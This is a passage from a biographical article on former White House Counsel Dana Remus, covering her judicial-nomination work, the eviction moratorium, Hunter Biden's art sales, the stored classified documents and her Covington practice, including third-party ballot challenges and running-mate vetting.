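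Trump might well have released the papers even without a precedent. The cases also differ because the attack on the Capitol happened in public and the appeals court had examined why Congress needed the records. But Remus's main safeguard, the claim that the circumstances were unique, was weaker than it looked, because a later White House could say the same about almost any scandal.

### Choosing judges

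Remus began work on judicial nominations a month before the inauguration. In a letter of December 22, 2020, she asked senators to suggest at least three candidates for every vacant seat on the federal district courts, where most federal cases begin (Remus, 2020). By custom, the Senate does not take up a district court nominee whom a home-state senator opposes, so a president needs the senators' help. Remus asked for names for existing vacancies by January 19 and for later ones within 45 days of their announcement. She was especially interested in public defenders, civil rights lawyers and legal aid lawyers, whose experience few judges shared.

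By late April 2021, senators from at least six states with two Democratic senators had missed a deadline for recommending judicial nominees, according to Bloomberg Law's *Biden Deadline for Judicial Nominees Challenges Senate Democrats* (2021). Many of them use commissions to screen applicants, some of which had to start up again after the Trump years. California's senators had more than 300 applications for 18 current and expected vacancies. Georgia's two new senators had taken office only on January 20, the day after the first deadline.

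Nancy Gertner, a former federal judge who chaired the Massachusetts commission, said that it needed more time to persuade people who had never imagined becoming judges to apply. Remus's goals of speed and a wider range of candidates did conflict, because the quickest way to fill a list is to call people the senators already know. Progressive critics thought the commissions themselves were the problem, because they would slow Biden down after four years in which Republicans had moved fast. Minnesota's senators met the deadline, sending a shortlist in early January, but in late April they were still waiting for Biden to choose.

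The pressure seemed to help elsewhere. Maryland sent its candidates before the inauguration and had two nominees in Biden's first group of 11, which he announced on March 30. No modern president had named so many so early. An aide to Eleanor Holmes Norton, who represents Washington, D.C., in the House, said the deadlines had prompted Norton to recommend a candidate quickly.

In Biden's first year, the Senate confirmed 40 judges. NPR reported that 80% were women and more than half were people of colour. By June 2022, nearly a third of his nominees had been public defenders. These results were close to what Remus had asked for in December 2020, though she shares the credit with the senators who ran the searches and the Democratic majority that confirmed the judges.

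One of the first 11 nominees was Ketanji Brown Jackson, a district judge and former public defender whom Biden chose for the appeals court in Washington. In January 2022, Justice Stephen Breyer announced his retirement from the Supreme Court, and Biden repeated his promise to nominate a Black woman. Klain called Remus "the quarterback of this whole process". She made phone calls, met Republicans and supervised the candidates' background checks.

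Biden nominated Jackson in February, and the Senate confirmed her on April 7 by 53 votes to 47. Three Republicans voted for her, but the Democrats could have confirmed her without them because the vice president would have broken a tie. The bigger risk was that something damaging would emerge about Jackson, so the background checks were probably the most important part of Remus's job. After the vote, Jackson thanked Remus for "awe-inspiring leadership".

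### The eviction moratorium

In September 2020, under Trump, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) temporarily banned landlords nationwide from evicting tenants who couldn't pay their rent. It relied on a 1944 law that allows "necessary" measures to stop disease from spreading between states. Landlords sued. On June 29, 2021, the Supreme Court voted 5–4 to leave the ban in place until it expired on July 31. But Justice Kavanaugh, who was in the majority, wrote that the CDC had exceeded its powers and that an extension would need a new law. With four other justices ready to end the ban at once, an extension looked likely to fail in court.

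Remus told Biden that Kavanaugh's warning ruled out extending the eviction ban, according to a *New York Times* report quoted in *The Other Members of Biden's Constitutional Brain Trust*, a post on The Volokh Conspiracy, a blog written mostly by law professors. Her office also turned down Rice and two other senior officials who asked about an extension. House Speaker Nancy Pelosi was furious. She told the White House to "get better lawyers" and recommended Laurence Tribe, a Harvard law professor.

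Klain called Tribe on Sunday, August 1, the day after the eviction ban expired. Tribe suggested that the CDC issue a new, narrower ban instead of extending the old one. Remus supported the plan after consulting Tribe and worked late on Monday to push it through, according to *Washington Post* reporting in The Volokh Conspiracy's *WaPo Explains How Laurence Tribe Flipped the Biden Administration*. Shepardson (2021) reported in *CDC rebuffs Biden bid to reinstate COVID-19 eviction moratorium* that the White House was still saying that Monday that the CDC had turned down Biden's request for a narrower ban because it lacked the authority. The CDC issued a narrower ban on Tuesday.

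The administration's lawyers reasoned that the June order was not a binding precedent, because only Kavanaugh had addressed the CDC's powers. The new ban applied only to counties with substantial or high rates of infection, and the Delta variant was spreading fast. Walter Dellinger, whom Remus had worked with on the campaign, and two Harvard professors thought the new ban was lawful for the time being but would probably lose in court. Biden said publicly that the litigation would at least give tenants more time to receive federal rent aid.

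Jack Goldsmith (2021), in *The Anatomy of a Screw Up*, argued that the administration had made a defensible policy look lawless. Under George W. Bush, Goldsmith had run the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which gives the executive branch its legal opinions. He pointed out that government lawyers routinely defend policies even when they expect to lose, as long as they have reasonable arguments. In his view, the administration's mistake was to announce in July that the Supreme Court had ruled out the policy, which it had not, and then to adopt it under political pressure. He argued that either a White House lawyer had misread the Court's order or nobody in the Counsel's office had corrected the officials who kept misdescribing it.

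Rozenshtein (2021), in *Did the Justice Department Give President Biden Legal Advice*, asked why the White House had gone to outside professors. Biden's press secretary said the CDC's lawyers and the Counsel's office had approved the ban, but she didn't know whether the Justice Department had been involved. Rozenshtein worried that lawyers who work so close to a president will be tempted to stretch the law in the president's favour. In each of her October letters on Trump's records, by contrast, Remus said she had consulted the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel.

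The new ban lasted 23 days. Six Supreme Court justices ended it on August 26 in *Alabama Association of Realtors v. Department of Health and Human Services* (2021). They read the 1944 law as covering measures such as fumigation and quarantine, and found it "difficult to imagine" the landlords losing. Breyer, dissenting with two colleagues, thought the new ban was much better targeted than the old one. Fewer than 20% of counties would have met its criteria in June, but over 90% did by late August, so in practice the new ban was hardly narrower.

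In July, Remus had correctly predicted how the Court would rule. Her later position was also defensible, because a policy that courts will probably strike down is not yet illegal. The policy gave tenants about three more weeks of protection, but the defeat limited what the CDC could do in a future emergency, as White House lawyers had feared.

### Hunter Biden's paintings

In 2021 a New York dealer, Georges Bergès, planned to sell paintings by the president's son Hunter for as much as $500,000 each. Federal ethics rules do not stop a president's adult child from selling art. But Hunter was a new artist whose work had no established value, so a buyer could overpay to win favour with the president.

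Remus's office advised on how the sales could go ahead without a conflict of interest. Under the arrangement the White House described in July 2021, Bergès would set the prices, reject any suspicious offer and keep the buyers' names from both Hunter Biden and the administration. The White House reasoned that officials could not favour buyers whose identities they didn't know.

Walter Shaub, who had led the Office of Government Ethics under Obama, called the arrangement "the perfect mechanism for funneling bribes". He wanted the names made public so that outsiders could check whether buyers were getting anything from the government. The secrecy could also fail, because a buyer could reveal a purchase at any time.

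Bergès told House investigators in January 2024 that Hunter Biden knew who had bought most of the art by value. The largest buyer was his friend and lawyer Kevin Morris. Bergès also said that he had never discussed an ethics agreement with the White House. This does not prove that any buyer received a favour, but it supports Shaub's view that disclosure would have been safer. As a scholar, Remus had criticised federal judges for relying on a code of conduct that was only advisory, but the art arrangement depended on a private dealer's promises, which the White House had no obvious way to enforce. It is unknown how much of the arrangement was her own idea.

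### Departure

The White House announced on June 15, 2022, that Remus was leaving. Biden credited her with helping to "reinstate a culture of adherence to the rule of law", according to Michigan Public. On June 22 she sent the Archives another letter about Trump's claims of privilege. She left in July, and her deputy Stuart Delery, who had been handling legal questions about the pandemic, took over as Counsel.

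## Private practice since 2022

Remus joined Covington & Burling as a partner in October 2022. Covington placed her in four practices: congressional investigations, white-collar defence and investigations, public policy, and election and political law. Her only earlier law firm job was as a junior associate at Cravath.

A congressional committee investigating a company usually starts with a letter asking for documents. The company's lawyers make sure nobody destroys anything relevant, then negotiate how much to hand over and by when. If the committee wants to question someone, the lawyers prepare that person for a voluntary interview, a sworn deposition or a public hearing. A committee can also issue a subpoena, which is a legal order to comply, and the full House or Senate can vote to hold a person who defies it in contempt. No judge supervises the process, and committees can publish what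 they receive. Committees also claim that they need not respect attorney-client privilege, which in court protects a client's confidential talks with a lawyer.

Political law is more routine and involves checking a client's plans against the rules before anyone donates. Federal law bars companies from giving money directly to candidates for federal office, and some states and cities refuse contracts to firms whose executives have donated to certain officials. White-collar work means defending clients suspected of offences such as fraud or bribery, and public policy work means advising clients on new laws and regulations.

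Biden's ethics pledge barred departing appointees from lobbying his administration for two years or until the administration ended, whichever came later. It did not stop Remus from representing clients before Congress.

### Biden's stored papers

Remus had been at Covington for about a month when the president's personal lawyers found classified documents at the Penn Biden Center, a Washington office of the University of Pennsylvania that Biden had used after his vice presidency. As White House Counsel, she had tried to collect his files from the office a few months earlier, so investigators wanted to know what she had done and why.

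The fullest account is special counsel Robert Hur's *Report of the Special Counsel on the Investigation Into Unauthorized Removal* (2024). According to it, Remus began the effort in May 2022. She said she wanted to prepare for possible congressional inquiries into the Biden family's activities between 2017 and 2019. After she learned that the office held both papers and personal belongings, the plan expanded to removing everything that belonged to Biden. Anything relevant to an inquiry would go to Patrick Moore, one of Biden's personal lawyers, in Boston. Moore and Bob Bauer would review it and tell the Counsel's office what they found. Purely personal items would go to Biden's home in Delaware.

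Biden's former assistant, Kathy Chung, offered to pack. On June 28 she spent about half an hour moving files from drawers into boxes, without reading them, and emailed Remus that there were 13 boxes. Many of these had been packed years before. Two days later, Remus went to the office with a member of her staff and an adviser to the First Lady. They found far more than 13 boxes, with some material still loose, and left without taking anything. Photographs from March 2021 supported her description of the amount of material. She later asked Moore to deal with the material, and left the White House in July.

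Moore first visited on October 12. He told investigators that the job had not been urgent, because nobody expected to find classified or presidential records. On November 2 he opened an envelope marked "EYES ONLY" and found documents with classification markings. The Counsel's office, by then under Stuart Delery, notified the National Archives. Hur concluded that no criminal charges were warranted, and he made no accusation against Remus in describing her part in the case.

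House Republicans were more suspicious. In a May 5, 2023 letter to Remus, the House Oversight Committee (2023) asked why she had given what looked like a personal errand to Chung, who by then worked at the Department of Defense, and why she had used Chung's private phone and email. The committee also pointed out that Remus first contacted Chung on May 24, 2022, the deadline for Trump's office to hand over classified documents under a grand jury subpoena. It implied that the Trump case had prompted her to check Biden's papers.

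The committee offered no evidence for this beyond the date. If Remus had suspected the boxes held classified documents, leaving them in an office for another four months would have been strange. She also wrote to Chung from her White House account, a poor choice for anyone trying to hide the exchange. A text message from Chung to Bauer in October 2022 fits Hur's version: "Dana went there in June, but decided it was too much to take".

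The committee was right that the public account was incomplete, since Bauer's published timeline began on November 2 and omitted the months of work before it. In the House Oversight Committee's *Comer: Classified Documents Timeline Contradicts White House's and President Biden's Attorney's Public Statements* (2023), the chairman, James Comer, argued there was "no reasonable explanation" for so many White House staff taking an interest in personal papers. Hur's report gave such an explanation four months later. But Jamie Raskin, the committee's senior Democrat, had already said that Chung knew of no classified documents there until the lawyers found them, according to Fox News' *Rep Comer claims testimony Biden's former assistant on classified docs undermines White House narrative*.

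Remus's explanation raises a separate question of whether gathering these papers was the White House Counsel's job. The Counsel represents the presidency, and the papers came from years when Biden held no office. A congressional inquiry into a sitting president is partly the Counsel's business, and she planned to send the files to his private lawyers. Still, it would have been cleaner for those lawyers, who eventually collected the files, to do so from the start.

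Comer subpoenaed her for a deposition on November 13, 2023, as the House Oversight Committee's *Comer Issues Subpoena to Former White House Counsel Dana Remus* (2023) announced. House Oversight Democrats replied that Republicans had not followed up for more than five months after their first letter. The Democrats also said the White House was trying to accommodate the subpoena, despite constitutional concerns about forcing a president's former lawyer to testify. In August 2024, Republican staff of the House Oversight, Judiciary, and Ways and Means Committees complained in the *Report of the Impeachment Inquiry of Joseph R. Biden Jr* (2024) that the White House had refused to make relevant witnesses available. Remus did answer questions from Hur's investigators, and his footnotes cite a transcript of at least 148 pages.

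### Third-party candidates in 2024

Remus had returned to campaign work by March 2024, when *The New York Times* reported, in an article excerpted on Election Law Blog, that she and Robert Lenhard were leading a Democratic legal effort against third-party and independent candidates. Lenhard was her colleague at Covington and a former chairman of the Federal Election Commission, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Holder, Covington Tapped to Vet Harris Vice President Contenders*. Democrats feared that Robert F. Kennedy Jr., Cornel West or the Green Party's Jill Stein could take enough votes from Biden in a close state to elect Trump. Lenhard said the aim was to make sure all the candidates were "playing by the rules".

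Those rules differ by state. A candidate without a major party's backing must usually collect thousands of signatures by a deadline and file forms, including a list of electors. Opponents can challenge the signatures or the paperwork before an election official or a judge. Democrats did this far more often than in earlier elections. In August, Ballot Access News (2024), a newsletter that favours easier access, counted eight presidential candidates or groups facing challenges, most of them from Democrats. No more than three had faced challenges in any earlier election.

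Some of the alleged faults were small. A Pennsylvania judge kept the Party for Socialism and Liberation off the ballot over its paperwork, as WHYY's *Democrats get a third-party hopeful knocked off Pennsylvania ballot* reported. In Nevada, Democrats objected that the Green Party's petition sheets lacked some required language. The state had supplied the form, and a judge ruled in August that the omission didn't matter, according to Ballot Access News' *Eight Wins, Seven Losses in Ballot Access Cases* (2024). Nevada's Supreme Court reversed that decision in September, keeping Stein off the ballot.

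West's spokesman, Edwin De Jesus, told The Current (*Third party candidates battle for spot on Georgia ballot*, 2024) that Georgia Democrats had planned their challenge before the campaign filed its papers, and that this showed "an attempt to suppress competition". The Washington Times (2024) noted that legal costs alone can cripple an independent campaign, so a challenge can work even if it fails in court.

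States have good reasons to ask for proof of support, and a party is entitled to point out that a rival hasn't supplied it. Republicans were also acting in their own interest. In Pennsylvania, a lawyer with close ties to their party was helping West get on the ballot. But the Nevada case is hard to defend as fair, because voters lost a choice over an official's mistake. It also fits poorly with the 2020 campaign, when Remus's team presented itself as protecting access to the vote. State parties and their allies brought these challenges, and it is unclear how closely she and Lenhard directed any one of them.

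The effort probably made no difference to the result. Trump won every swing state, and in each one where Stein was on the ballot, his margin was larger than her total vote.

### Vetting Harris's running mates

Biden withdrew on July 21, 2024, and endorsed his vice president, Kamala Harris. She immediately asked Remus and Eric Holder, another Covington partner, to lead the search for a running mate, according to *Picking a running mate*, an Associated Press account published by ABC News. Remus also became a senior adviser to the campaign.

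Vetting normally takes months. Lawyers search a candidate's finances, private records and past statements for anything that could embarrass the campaign. Remus and Holder's team formally vetted nine people and finished the first round in 11 days. They and other advisers presented their findings to Harris on August 3. She interviewed three finalists the next day and chose Tim Walz, the governor of Minnesota, on August 6.

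One finalist, Governor Josh Shapiro of Pennsylvania, wrote in a memoir published in January 2026 that Remus called him on his way to the interview with Harris and asked, "Have you ever been an agent of the Israeli government?" Shapiro, who is Jewish, told her the question was offensive. She replied that they had to ask, then asked whether he had ever communicated with an undercover agent of Israel. He wondered how he could know. In *Shapiro says Harris' vetting team asked whether he was 'an agent of...'*, Dovere also quotes his comment on her role: "Remus was just doing her job. I get it." Shapiro directed his criticism at the people around Harris.

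Deborah Lipstadt, Biden's former envoy on antisemitism, was harsher and called the questions "classic antisemitism". According to The Times of Israel's *Pennsylvania's Shapiro*, people familiar with the vetting then told CNN that the team had also asked Walz whether he was an agent of China, because of his many trips there.

Asking about foreign ties is an ordinary part of vetting, and Shapiro had briefly worked at the Israeli embassy early in his career. If the team asked Walz a similar question, that weakens the charge that it singled Shapiro out for being Jewish. The second question was clumsy, since no honest answer could have told the campaign much. Both accounts come from interested parties. Shapiro and Harris are possible rivals for the 2028 nomination, and the sources who mentioned Walz appeared to be close to Harris. Remus did not respond to *The New York Times*, and CNN could not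 reach her.

### Clients, client notes and artificial intelligence

Little of Remus's private work is public because law firms rarely name their clients. According to *Kamala Harris's VP Vetting Team*, an article on the conservative news site the Washington Free Beacon, she represented Columbia University during the campus protests over the war in Gaza. A House committee was investigating antisemitism at Columbia in 2024, and her practice handles problems of this kind.

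More is known about her work for ActBlue, the online platform many Democratic candidates use to collect donations. Foreigners cannot legally donate to American campaigns, and Republicans had long accused ActBlue of failing to screen them out. ActBlue hired Covington to review its procedures. The review, which Remus led, criticised its safeguards and warned that its chief executive, Regina Wallace-Jones, may have misled Congress, according to Lucas (2026), in *Congress Seeks Cooperation From Former Biden Lawyer in ActBlue Probe*, an article in the conservative Daily Signal. In June 2026, three House committee chairs asked Remus to cooperate with their own investigation.

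This put her in a difficult position, because lawyers must generally keep a client's confidences unless the client agrees to release them, and congressional committees don't accept that this duty binds Congress. The review reflects well on her, because after nearly a decade of working for Democratic politicians, she gave an important Democratic organisation advice that it can't have wanted to hear.

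Remus is also a named author of at least 11 client notes, short articles that explain a legal development and advertise the firm's services. The earliest, on Covington's privacy blog, covers the National Cybersecurity Strategy of March 2023. The note warned that if the government carried out the strategy, technology companies, federal contractors and operators of critical infrastructure would have more responsibility for security.

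The others, from 2024 to 2026, are on Covington's political law blog, and most are about investigations. One told government contractors to expect more scrutiny from Republican-led committees. Two written before the 2026 midterm elections warned companies that a Democratic majority would issue many subpoenas of its own and that Democrats were already preparing for this. Another recommended that buyers of a company check whether Congress might investigate it, since they could inherit the problem. There is also a guide for congressional chiefs of staff whose boss has been accused of wrongdoing.

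These notes are not a reliable guide to her opinions. In November 2024, weeks after working to elect Harris, she signed a guide for people hoping to be appointed by Trump. A 2026 note called *NRSC v. FEC* a "major decision" that strengthened political parties. In that case the Supreme Court struck down limits on how much a party can spend in coordination with its candidates. The note explained what parties could now do, and its summary took no position on whether the Court was right.

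None of the 11 notes is mainly about AI, although one version of her Covington profile says that she advises clients in "technology with a focus on artificial intelligence". The privacy blog carried the same wording in May 2026, but neither page names an AI client or describes a case. Covington's brochure *Artificial Intelligence* describes the work of the whole firm, which advises both developers and users of AI on products from self-driving cars to conversational assistants. Given her other practices, Remus probably helps technology companies deal with Congress and regulators. There is no public sign that her study with Frank Levy led to this work.

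In her only known public remark on AI policy since joining the firm, she told an audience that legislative guardrails on AI were still a long time coming, according to an undated Law360 report, *Ex-White House Counsel Says AI Rules Are A Long Way Off*. The remark was a prediction, so it does not establish what she thinks legislators should do.

Her newest profile, on the political law blog in September 2026, shows her still at Covington. It lists technology among her clients' industries but no longer mentions AI, though this may only mean that someone rewrote the page. Congressional investigations, fourth in the older list of her work, now come first.
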